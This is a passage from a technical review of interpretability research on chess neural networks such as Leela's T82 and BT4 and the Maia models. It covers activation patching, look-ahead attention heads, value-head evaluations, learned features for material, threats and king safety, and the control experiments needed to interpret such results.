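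The effects appeared in the same order as in solved puzzles. Patching the later moves' target squares had unusually large effects in the middle and late layers, but these declined after layer 11 as the 1st move's target became dominant. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the right move started with less probability, so patching could reduce it by less. The researchers counted look-ahead as present when patching the 3rd move's target had a larger effect than 95% of the same patches on random squares, and 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles met this criterion.

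Setting L12H12's key weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, this one weight had a larger effect than the other 4,095 together. In one position, zeroing it reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The experiment also found a backup. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13, one layer before the end. They then cut the connection from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target and read the policy at that layer:

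| Weights set to zero | Right move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The connection in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The connection in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

L13H3 can partly replace L12H12, so patching either head alone may understate how much the network relies on the information they move. L12H17 showed a similar effect in a separate test. These results all concern the move output, and no one has tested whether L13H3 also acts as a backup for the evaluation.

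The last feed-forward step appears to cause most of the overrides, since the right move still ranked first after the final attention step in 63.4% of the overridden puzzles. The researchers attribute the overrides to a learned preference for safe play.

The value head makes a similar mistake. On the overridden puzzles, it gives the side to move an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% on solved puzzles. After the winning move is played, the average on the overridden puzzles rises to 75.6%. The higher estimate therefore comes from evaluating the later position, and the two outputs don't contradict each other on the original one.

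To see how closely they agree, Sandmann and colleagues compared two estimates. One is the value head's direct output for a position $s$. The other evaluates the position after each legal move $m$ and weights the results by the policy head's probabilities:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m)$$

Here $\pi(m \mid s)$ is the probability of the move and $V(s \to m)$ is the evaluation after it, from the original player's point of view.

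| Puzzles | Estimate | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | Value head | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| Overridden | Weighted over moves | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| Solved | Value head | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Solved | Weighted over moves | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% |

The estimates are close, although the direct output puts more probability on a draw. On the overridden puzzles, the winning move accounts for 56% of the weighted win probability. The policy head gives this move a probability of 16.9%, and the value head estimates that it wins about three quarters of the time. The estimates are close because the value head learns to predict the results of games in which players choose moves much as the policy head does, although the training loss doesn't explicitly enforce this.

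This gives another reason to expect a patch on the decisive line to change both outputs. For example, suppose White wins 89% of the time after the best move and 10% after any other. If a patch lowers the best move's probability from 80% to 50%, its log odds fall by 1.39. White's win probability, weighted by the move probabilities, falls from 73.2% to 49.5%, or by 1.02 in log odds. An evaluation that followed the move probabilities would fall by about as much. Patches that change the evaluation much more than this calculation predicts may carry information that only the value head uses, and L14H3 is an obvious head to test first.

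### High-value and low-value features in BT4

Evidence about BT4, the newer network, comes from learned features, not from patching between pairs of positions. Lin and colleagues extracted 16,384 features for each feed-forward step. To interpret a feature, they inspected the positions where it was most active, wrote a rule for when it should be active, and tested the rule on a larger sample.

Two features in the last layer seem to represent the evaluation itself:

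| Feature | Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value (8947) | Active on every square when the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value (4046) | Active on every square when the predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The scale is presumably win minus loss, in which case the thresholds correspond to expected scores above 0.9 and below 0.1. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. The rule therefore usually holds where the high-value feature is active, but the feature is inactive on more than half of the squares where the rule holds. Lin and colleagues suggest that low recall often means that several narrower features each cover some of the cases. A precision of 89.9% is also less impressive if many positions in the sample are nearly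 won.

The same layer has a feature for the target square of the network's preferred move, with 99.2% precision and 78.7% recall. Unlike the value features, it marks a particular square. This difference fits how the two output heads work, since the policy head compares individual squares and the value head can use the whole board.

A separate measurement supports the local part of this picture. For 1,000 random positions, the researchers removed features one at a time and recorded the effect on the probability of the top move. With $E_p$ for the total size of these effects on square $p$, they calculated

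$$\mathrm{MCR} = \frac{E_{\text{start}} + E_{\text{target}}}{\sum_p E_p}$$

which is the share that comes from the move's own two squares. For the most influential features, it rises through the network and approaches 1 by layer 14. The late concentration that patching found in T82's puzzles thus also appears in BT4, and in ordinary positions, though again for the move output.

The evidence for the value features is only correlational. The rules compare a feature's activity with the network's prediction, and the interventions measure only changes in move probabilities. The value head may not use a feature that is active in won positions. The feature could be active because one side has much more material, or because the network has already computed the result elsewhere.

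A direct test would subtract the high-value feature's contribution from all 64 squares at once and record the change in win log odds. Removing it from one square might do little, because the other 63 would still carry the same signal. A control could subtract an equally large contribution in a random direction. If only removing the real feature lowers the win log odds, the value head depends on a signal that covers the whole board, and patching one square at a time would largely miss it.

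## What is known about material, threats and king safety

No published study appears to patch activations between positions that differ in material, a threat or king safety and record how Leela's win, draw and loss probabilities change. Evidence about these three concepts comes from other methods. Some researchers remove pieces from the board and compare the evaluations. Others read concepts from a network's activations, or change the activations and record which move the network prefers. The patching results for T82's value head concern the squares of a winning line, where a threat, the material it wins and the danger to a king usually occur together.

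### Material

BT4 has features that mark individual pieces from the first layer on. Lin and colleagues found one active where the mover has a pawn and another active where the opponent has a knight, both with 100% precision and recall in their sample. This is unsurprising, since the input lists every piece. A network with these features could count material, but their presence doesn't show that its evaluation depends on a count.

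The direct way to measure how much a piece matters to an evaluation is to remove it and evaluate the position again. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of piece $x$ in position $P$ as

$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

where $E$ is an engine's evaluation and $P \setminus x$ is the position without the piece. They calculated about 12 million such values with Stockfish 17 for positions from grandmaster games, then trained small networks to predict them. Networks that received only the piece's type, colour and square were off by 0.78 pawns on average. Adding a summary of the whole board reduced the error to 0.65 pawns. The better network valued one black bishop on g7 at 4.5 pawns when White's pawns blocked its diagonal, and another on the same square at 9.5 pawns when it took part in an attack. Removing a piece therefore usually changes more than the material count.

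Averages over many positions come closer to the conventional values. Tang and colleagues report that in 2020 DeepMind used AlphaZero's predicted results to estimate that a knight is worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. So the evaluation of a network much like Leela's responds to material. For two positions that differ by one piece, $v_x$ is also the gap that patching is used to explain, and measuring it on T82 takes only two ordinary runs.

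Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, divides an entire evaluation among the pieces. SHAP is a general method for explaining a model's output, based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The contribution of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq x' \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

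where $x'$ is the set of all $n$ pieces other than the kings, and $f(x_S)$ is White's winning chance when the board holds only the kings and the pieces in $S$. The weights make $\phi_i$ the average change from adding piece $i$, over every order in which the pieces could join a board with two bare kings. That empty board counts as 0.5, and adding all the contributions to 0.5 gives the evaluation of the full position.

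A piece's SHAP value can differ from the effect of removing the piece. Suppose White has only a rook and a bishop, each of which raises the winning chance from 0.5 to 0.6 alone, while together they raise it to 0.9. Removing the rook lowers the winning chance by 0.3. The rook's SHAP value is 0.2, the average of 0.1 when it is added first and 0.3 when it is added second.

In one of Spinnato's examples, a white rook contributes 0.56 to White's chances and a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes only 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn on f4 helps Black, because without it White could give mate in some of the reduced positions. The method samples at most 10,000 reduced positions. If one is illegal, the method switches the side to move, and if the position is still illegal, it counts the position as a draw.

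Spinnato also compares Stockfish with Leela on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. A white rook on f6 contributes much more than Black's queen on h8 to Stockfish's evaluation, while the two pieces contribute similar amounts to Leela's. Both evaluations come from complete engines, which normally search, so the comparison doesn't isolate Leela's value head.

Both methods use only the engine's input and output, so they can't distinguish a network that represents a rook's value at the rook's square from one that spreads it over the board if the two always give the same evaluations. They are a baseline for patching because they measure the size of the effect that patching is used to locate.

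### One pawn, removed in two ways

Lin and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of a missing pawn inside Leela. In the position where White can mate on h7, BT4 divides most of its probability among three moves. The researchers removed White's g2 pawn in one test, and in another left it on the board but switched off the feature that marks it.

| Move | Original position | g2 pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature switched off on g2 |
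|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The edit on the board changes BT4's input on all 64 squares. The edit inside the network only subtracts one feature's contribution from the g2 vector in layer 0. It leaves the other 63 vectors unchanged at that point, including any information they hold about the pawn. Yet it raises the log odds of the mating move by 3.17, which is 96% of the 3.31 increase from the edit on the board. The information about the pawn in the other squares' vectors was therefore not enough to maintain the original move probabilities.

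The agreement also makes it unlikely that subtracting the feature merely damaged the network, because arbitrary damage would probably not match the result of a real change to the board so closely. The match is looser for the other two moves. Removing the pawn leaves the queen capture on d7 more likely than the pawn capture on g7, but switching off the feature reverses that order.

Activation patching would instead replace the whole g2 vector with the one from the run without the pawn, including any information that the square is now empty. Running that patch as well would show whether the rest of the vector matters.

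Why would a distant pawn affect a mate in one? The pawn stands in front of White's king and defends White's queen on h3. Lin and colleagues followed both roles through later features:

- A layer 10 feature for queen exchanges, which tends to be stronger when the queen has a defender, became 37% weaker on h3. Suppressing it directly, at double strength, raised the mating move by only 3.62 percentage points and the capture on d7 by 2.03.
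- A layer 8 feature for possible checks by an enemy rook or queen disappeared from g2 and appeared on g7. Copying its original g2 activation to g7, with the pawn still in place, lowered the pawn capture on g7 from 35.78% to 32.58%.

The researchers conclude that BT4 overrates defensive considerations in this position. But each of these steps is far smaller than the effect it is supposed to explain, a rise of about 62 points for the mate and a fall of about 35 for the pawn capture. The queen-exchange feature also can't explain why the capture on d7 became so unlikely, because suppressing that feature made the capture more likely. There is strong evidence that the pawn feature matters, but most of how it affects the move is still unknown.

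These results come from one position and concern move probabilities, not the evaluation. They can't be attributed to material alone, because the pawn also shelters the king and is the queen's only stated defender. The evaluation might even rise when White loses the pawn. If every move other than the mate won half the time, weighting the results by the move probabilities would give White a 64% chance of winning with the pawn and 96% without it. A perfect evaluation would be a certain win in both cases. Recording the value head's output in the original run and the two altered ones would show whether and how BT4's evaluation changes.

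### Threats

BT4's features for threats are less exact than those for pieces. Lin and colleagues checked several against simple rules:

| Layer | What the feature appears to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | An enemy piece that the mover's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8 | A square where an enemy rook or queen could soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
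| 13 | A square where the mover's queen or rook could give check or mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |

Monroe and colleagues likewise found features for forks and pins in Maia-3 that activate on the squares involved in the tactic. Such features show that the networks compute something about threats, which the input doesn't list, but finding them doesn't establish whether the output depends on them.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human of a given rating would play. They collected over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher settings. They then trained probes for 172 concepts, including threats to individual pieces and the safety of the king and queen.

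The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points between rating settings, so the information was about equally readable whether the network played well or badly. But at settings too low for the network to find the best move, 93.7% of its moves failed to deal with the concept in question, for instance by neither moving nor defending an attacked piece.

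Jiao and colleagues next strengthened learned features associated with each concept. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. Retraining only the layer that turns the final activations into moves raised the share to 82.8%. The activations already contained the information about threats, but the output layer had made little use of it. Leela's value head could also make little use of information that can be read from the network's activations.

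In Leela itself, the best evidence that threat information affects a move comes from two more interventions in Lin and colleagues' mating position. Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending h7, so White's queen can capture there safely.

A layer 0 feature marks the squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. It is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 9.32%, a drop of 1.37 in log odds. Four later features on h7 dropped to zero, including one for a knight blocking a rook's defence and one for queen checks near the enemy king. A layer 13 feature that marks h7 as a place for mate weakened by 31.5%.

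The copied activation came from another square in the same run, not from a run on another position. Removing the knight from g7 would make the rook defend h7 on the board itself, but it would also change the material and take away White's pawn capture on g7. The internal edit therefore isolates the defence better than any small change to the pieces could, but it may give the network a combination of activations that no real position produces.

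The other intervention targeted White's bishop on d3, which supports the queen on h7. Lin and colleagues found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this connection in all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%, but this overstates how much BT4 normally relies on them, because doubling the subtraction removes the original signal and also adds its opposite. The three features write to the residual stream in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, where 1 means identical. If other layers carry the same information, patching any single head may have little effect.

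The closest evidence on the value output is still Jenner and colleagues' finding that patching the 3rd move's target square lowers T82's win log odds. A threat would often be carried out on that square, but no control separates the effect of the threat from the effect of what it wins. Work on single tactics also tends to measure effects on moves, as in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which studies knight forks by removing attention heads.

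### King safety, layer by layer

King safety is the least well defined of the three concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al.) uses Stockfish's king safety score, which combines attackers, pawn shelter and other terms. A probe trained on the total can't show which of these terms a network represents.

Sandmann and colleagues used the same kind of score without training a probe. They asked which concepts T82's moves would improve if the network stopped at a given layer. For each legal move $m$ from position $s$ to position $s'$, Stockfish 8 gives the change in concept $c$, which is $\Delta c_m = c(s') - c(s)$. The expected concept change at layer $\ell$ is

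$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of the move when the policy head reads the vectors from that layer. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 30% to one that worsens it by 30, the expected change is $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 30 = 5$.

The researchers averaged this over 10,000 positions from computer games. In the early and middle layers, the preferred moves tended to create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, the preferences shifted towards protecting the mover's king and reducing the opponent's threats. By the final layer, the four averages were similar.

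The sizes of the averages are hard to compare between concepts, because many moves leave a given score unchanged and pull its average towards zero. The trend for one concept across layers is more reliable, but it describes only the moves each layer favours. Stockfish calculates the concept from the resulting positions, so a layer could favour safe moves without representing king safety, perhaps because it favours quiet moves in general.

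### Pushing T82 away from defence

To test whether this late caution makes T82 reject winning moves, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations. They calculated the direction in which a small change to the square vectors after layer $\ell$ would most increase the final policy's expected concept change. They averaged this direction over all squares and 10,000 positions, scaled it to length 1, and added it to every square:

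$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\overline{\lVert h \rVert}\,\hat{g}$$

Here $h_s$ is the vector of square $s$, $\overline{\lVert h \rVert}$ is the average length of such vectors at that layer, $\hat{g}$ is the shared direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the concept's influence on the network's choice of moves.

Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13 had the strongest effect. It raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4% on a general set of 10,000, where the researchers chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other. With $\alpha = -0.5$, a shift half as long as a typical square vector, T82 solved 519 new puzzles and failed 129 it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of a separate set of 8,595 overridden puzzles.

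| Concept | Best solve rate | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's threats | 92.4% | Across the network, most at layer 13 |
| Mover's threats and the exposure of the opponent's king | At least 91.8% each | Across the network |
| Safety of the mover's king | 90.9% | Only in the last layers |
| No intervention | 88.6% | |

King safety in the ordinary sense, the safety of one's own king, had the weakest effect of the four. The main result is better evidence about threats. Pushing in random directions did much worse than pushing along the threat concepts, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

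The effect may still come partly from a preference for forcing moves. In 98.3% of the overridden puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each concept separates these moves from the alternatives. Concepts that separated them better tended to work better, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.37 on two measures of success. The opponent's threats, the mover's threats and the exposure of the enemy king worked better than this relationship predicts, but the safety of the mover's own king did so only slightly.

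A push may also work at a layer other than the one that represents the concept. Pushing T82 after layer 2 towards exposing the enemy king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, nearly as much as the best late push. In the overridden puzzles that this push recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the right move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. Each push adds the same vector to all 64 squares, so pushing can't identify which squares matter.

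The direction in this experiment comes from the policy head's probabilities, and success is judged by whether T82 plays the right moves. The altered vectors also pass through layer 14 to the value head, so the evaluation may change too, but the published results don't show whether it rises or falls, or by how much. Giving less weight to the opponent's threats might raise T82's evaluation of every position, including lost ones. Recording the win, draw and loss probabilities during the same runs would test this.

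T82's value head favours the position after the right move in 97.0% of the overridden puzzles. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, so once the first move is on the board, the value head usually favours the winning attack even though the player is about to give up material. This also helps the full engine, which spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data.

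But this comparison, like piece removal, measures the effect of changing the input. At the original position, the value head's output is as unfavourable as the policy head's. The evaluation there might lack information about threats or king safety, or that information might be present but outweighed. Patching would be needed to tell which.

### Predictions for a patching experiment

The predictions below describe what patching would show if T82 stored one of these concepts in a particular place. They are derived from the architecture and the evidence above, since nobody has published the measurements. Let $G = v(\text{clean}) - v(\text{corr})$ be the gap in evaluation between the two positions. Suppose a researcher noises one square at a time after a middle or late layer, by which point the information could have moved from the edited square to others.

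| Where T82 keeps the difference | Effect on the edited piece's square | Effect on the king's square | Effect on any other square |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the piece's square | $G$ | 0 | 0 |
| On the king's square | 0 | $G$ | 0 |
| In equal shares on all squares | $G/64$ | $G/64$ | $G/64$ |
| As a full copy on every square, any one of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the information behind a gap of 0.8 in win log odds were split equally across the 64 squares, patching one square would have an effect of 0.0125, which would barely show on a map of the board. If every square held a full copy, noising one square would have no effect, although denoising any single square would restore the whole gap.

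Patching random groups of squares can separate the first three cases from the last, and local storage from equal shares. If one square holds everything, a random group of $k$ squares includes it with probability $k/64$, so the average effect is $kG/64$. Equal shares give the same average but a different spread. With 32 squares, local storage gives an effect of $G$ for half of the groups and 0 for the other half, whereas equal shares give $G/2$ every time. Full copies give 0 for every group of fewer than 64 squares.

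Information about **material** could stay on each piece's own square in T82, because the value head has separate weights for every square and could add up the total itself. In the pair that differs by White's b2 pawn, the patching effect would then remain on b2 up to layer 14, and patching attention heads would do little. If the network instead adds up material in the body, patching one or more heads should have a large effect, and the effect on b2 should move to the squares that receive the total. Tang and colleagues' results make a purely local account unlikely, since a piece's value depends so much on the pieces around it.

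The effect of a threat could appear on the attacker's square or the target's. When White's rook moves from e1 to d1 and attacks an undefended knight on d5, the two positions at first differ on e1 and d1. The results for winning lines suggest the effect would move to d5 in the middle layers, because T82's evaluation already depends on the squares where future moves land. One of the 29 heads that follow rook moves could plausibly carry it there. If the effect on d5 reflects the threat, it should shrink when a pawn on c6 defends the knight.

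**King safety** may be represented on squares near the king rather than on the king's own square. BT4's features for checks and mating threats are active on nearby squares such as g2, g7 and h7. If T82 works similarly, patching g1 alone could miss most of the effect of removing the g2 pawn, while patching g1 together with f1, h1, f2, g2 and h2 would capture it. The mirror-image group around b1, patched with the same activations, is a suitable control. If the measure detects only a missing pawn, that group should have the larger effect for a pair without the b2 pawn.

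In BT4 the same maps would be harder to read, because the difference starts on all 64 squares. The g2 case suggests that a pawn's own square can still matter most there, at least for the choice of move. Patching the whole g2 vector after layer 0 in that position, and recording both the move and evaluation outputs, would test whether the same is true of the evaluation. If it is, this one patch should also reproduce most of the change in the win, draw and loss probabilities.

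## How far the result depends on the positions and controls chosen

The puzzles behind the T82 results are unusual even among chess puzzles. After Jenner and colleagues filtered the set, the first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of puzzles, up from 47%. Most of these puzzles involve sacrifices, in which the player moves a piece to a square where the opponent captures it. Filtering probably raised their share because the weak network tends to overlook them.

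The researchers also tested the two groups separately. The effects on the best move were generally much stronger in puzzles where the first two target squares coincide. The colour scale for patching single heads is labelled up to 0.4 for that group and up to 0.15 for the other.

Averages over the whole set depend on the mix of puzzles. Suppose patching a head lowers the log odds of the best move by 0.45 when the first two targets coincide and by 0.15 when they differ. The average drop is 0.40 if the targets coincide in 83% of the puzzles, but 0.29 if they coincide in 47%.

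For L12H12, the split reverses one of the main findings. Over the whole set, the one weight linking the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target matters much more than the other 4,095 together. When the 1st and 2nd moves have different targets, the other 4,095 matter more, and their effect is larger than over the whole set. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have another function in these puzzles. They also checked whether the head sends information to the 2nd move's target instead, but cutting that connection had even less effect.

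All of these splits concern the move output. Jenner and colleagues published the value results only for the whole set, so the large effect of L14H3 on the evaluation could come mainly from sacrifices.

### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

Cruz divided the puzzles more finely, using the same fine-tuned T82 and again measuring the move output. Each group's name has one digit per move, representing the move's target square. The first target square is 1, each new square gets the next unused digit, and a move to an earlier target square repeats that square's digit. A prefix shows whether the line ends in checkmate (M) or not (N). In the puzzle where a knight goes to g6, a pawn captures it and a rook mates on h4, the targets are g6, g6 and h4, so the puzzle belongs to group M112.

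| Group | What happens in the line | Heads with a strong effect on the best move |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves to another square | L12H12, with an effect of 0.73 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The opponent moves to another square, and the player captures there | None |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None |

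The largest effect that Cruz found for any head in the three-move puzzles was 0.73, which would lower a probability of 50% to 33%. A researcher who had started with group 123 might never have noticed L12H12.

The 3rd move's target square also varies in importance. Patching it has the largest effect in group 112, a smaller one in 123 and the smallest in 122. In five-move lines, the 5th move's target follows the same order according to the group's last three digits, so it matters a lot in 11223, less in 11234 and very little in 11233. In some longer lines, namely groups 11222 and 12223, patching L12H17 has a strong effect and patching L12H12 has little. Groups 12334 and 12344 don't fit the rule Cruz proposes for when L12H12 is active. Some groups are also small, since Cruz included any with more than 50 puzzles.

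The connection in L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more when it doesn't. Separating these cases would be especially useful for studying the evaluation, because win log odds exaggerate changes in nearly decided positions, so mating puzzles could dominate the average effect on the value output. Such puzzles are common in this kind of data. Sandmann and colleagues report that, among puzzles in which T82 finds the right move at a middle layer and then drops it, 45.6% end in mate.

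The choice of corrupted position can itself affect the results. Cruz found that squares outside the winning line had more effect in the last layer. These were usually the destination squares of the move the network prefers in the corrupted position. Patching them makes the network favor that move more, so the best move loses probability, but the evaluation need not fall.

### A control direction with a larger effect

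A study of a different chess network shows how a plausible result can fail a control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations to play without search. In an absolute pin, a piece can't legally move because it would expose its own king to a bishop, rook or queen. The study measured the network's value output.

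A linear probe detected whether a position contained a pin much better than probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained network or on random labels. The researchers then used mean-difference patching, which shifts the activations along the difference between their averages over positions with and without the concept, rather than copying them from a single run as ordinary patching does. Shifting along the pin direction changed the network's predicted value.

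The control was a direction for alignment, a broader concept that covers any king on the same line as an enemy bishop, rook or queen, whether or not this creates a pin. A shift along this direction changed the value more than a shift of the same length along the pin direction. The two directions are almost at right angles, so the pin direction wasn't a weaker version of the alignment direction. The value output responds to both, so the result isn't evidence of an effect specific to pins.

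Two further checks weakened the case. This network predicts which of several buckets the winning chances fall into. The shift often changed the predicted bucket but rarely changed the recommended move. A prediction near the border between two buckets can switch after a tiny change, so the number of switches can exaggerate the effect. The probe and the patching also peaked at different layers, both in this network and in a 9-million-parameter version, so the layer where a pin is easiest to read is a poor guide to where the shift has the most effect.

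An unchanged move does not refute a claim about the evaluation. The alignment control is a more serious problem, and it applies directly to king safety in Leela. A direction for "exposed king" should have a larger effect than directions for an open file, a missing pawn or an enemy queen nearby.

### A head for forks that grades knight moves

A knight fork is a knight move that attacks two pieces at once. David Litman, who wrote *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, had earlier looked for the part of Maia-3 that finds knight forks of the king and queen. He used the smallest Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers of eight attention heads. He ablated parts of the network and measured the effect on its move output.

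Removing head 5 of layer 5 cut the forking move's logit by 2.78 on average over 100 forks, which divides the move's odds relative to any other move by 16. Removing any other head in the layer changed the logit by at most 0.14. Across another 300 forks, head 5 was the most important head in the network, and it looked like a fork detector.

Every one of those forks was a knight move, however, so the experiments couldn't separate forks from knight moves. Litman then tried other types of move:

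| Move | Mean change in its logit without the head |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Knight attack on a queen, with no real threat | +0.56 |
| Knight attack on a rook, with no real threat | +0.13 |
| Good knight move that creates a threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that creates a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

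The head normally supports moves with negative numbers and suppresses those with positive ones. It has almost no effect on pawn forks, although the tactic is the same. It supports good knight moves and suppresses bad ones, most strongly those that attack nothing. It supports forks of the king and queen most because they are usually excellent knight moves.

The original measurement was correct, and repeating it on another thousand knight forks would have confirmed it. Only testing a different type of position could reveal that the label was wrong. In Leela, a head that seems to carry the material balance in tests that remove a pawn might instead respond to pawn structure. Removing a knight would help distinguish the two.

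Litman's later paper adds a more controlled comparison, in a Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, by keeping the forking move and editing the board around it. For instance, if the enemy king is moved to a nearby safe square, the knight move still attacks the queen but no longer gives check. Other edits leave only the check, or a double attack on lesser pieces.

The question was how deep in the network the important heads are. With $\Delta_{\ell,h}$ for the change in the move's logit after removing head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the average depth is

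$$\mathrm{depth} = \frac{\sum_{\ell,h} \ell\,|\Delta_{\ell,h}|}{\sum_{\ell,h} |\Delta_{\ell,h}|}$$

Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input. Raising it from 700 to 2500, with no change to the weights, moved the average depth for knight forks 0.88 layers later and for forks by other pieces 0.52 to 0.55 layers later. Two heads, L5H2 and L7H12, became four to eight times as important for knight forks, while L2H8 contributed about the same throughout. Which heads are important can therefore depend on an input other than the board position.

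The edited boards showed how much of this shift was due to the fork. For knights, the shift was 0.86 layers with the full fork, 0.40 with only the check and 0.34 with only the attack on the queen. For pawns, the fork and the check alone gave results too close to tell apart. Without the edited boards, someone studying pawn forks could have attributed the shift to the fork, even though it also occurs with the check alone.

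### Internal states that no position produces

Even with well-chosen positions, a patch can mislead because it combines activations from two runs, possibly in a way that no legal position produces. Suppose White's king is on g1, and a researcher copies the vector on that square from a run without White's g2 pawn into a run with it. The king's vector now reflects an open g-file, while the vector on g2 still encodes the pawn. Later layers never received such a combination in training, so their response to it may reveal little about how they evaluate real positions.

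Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use simple geometry to show why it is hard to avoid creating unnatural states when patching. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. The same happens with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

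They also measured the problem in language models, using three common methods: mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into learned features) and distributed alignment search (DAS, which learns which part of a state to swap). With all three, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

Such a difference can be harmless. If a later step multiplies the state by a matrix $M$, adding any $\delta$ with $M\delta = 0$ doesn't change that step's output. In T82, an unnatural change after layer 14 can't affect the evaluation if it lies in the directions that the value head's linear map removes, although it might affect the move. A change is harmful if it sets off computations that never occur on real inputs, because the output may then change as the researcher expected but for a reason that doesn't apply in normal play.

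One practical check comes from *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers. It measures how far a patched activation $a$ is from the usual ones with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of activations from normal runs. By default, it flags activations with $D$ above 2. It treats a flagged activation as harmful if the patch changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference, and as harmless otherwise.

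This check would need two changes for Leela, the first to its threshold. In 768 dimensions, a typical vector from a normal distribution has $D$ of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, so a cutoff of 2 would flag nearly every natural vector. A better cutoff is a high percentile of $D$ on real positions that the researcher didn't use to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

Second, when a researcher copies a whole square vector, the distance from natural activations should be measured on the other 63 squares, after the next attention layer has mixed the copied vector into them. The copied vector is itself natural, because it comes from a run on a real position, and only its combination with the other vectors is unusual. A large distance is a warning but doesn't prove that the effect is false, since an important patch should change later activations.

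Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training to keep altered states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the difference between the two without lowering accuracy. The penalty works for methods that are trained to find what to swap, but it can't be applied to plain copying, which involves no training.

In chess, researchers can often build a real position to test whether the network treats a patched state as an ordinary one. Suppose a patch on d5 is meant to transfer the information that White attacks the knight there, but leaves the vectors for White's rook unchanged. A position in which a different white piece attacks the knight has a similar combination of facts. If its evaluation is close to that of the patched run, the network probably treated the patched state as an ordinary threat. Patching larger groups of squares also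 helps keep the state natural, and a patch that covers every square where the two runs differ produces a fully natural state.

### Components that make up for a patch

A patch can also have too small an effect, because when one component stops supplying information, a later one may change its output and restore part of the result. In language models, researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect. It differs from duplication, in which a second copy was there all along and doesn't change.

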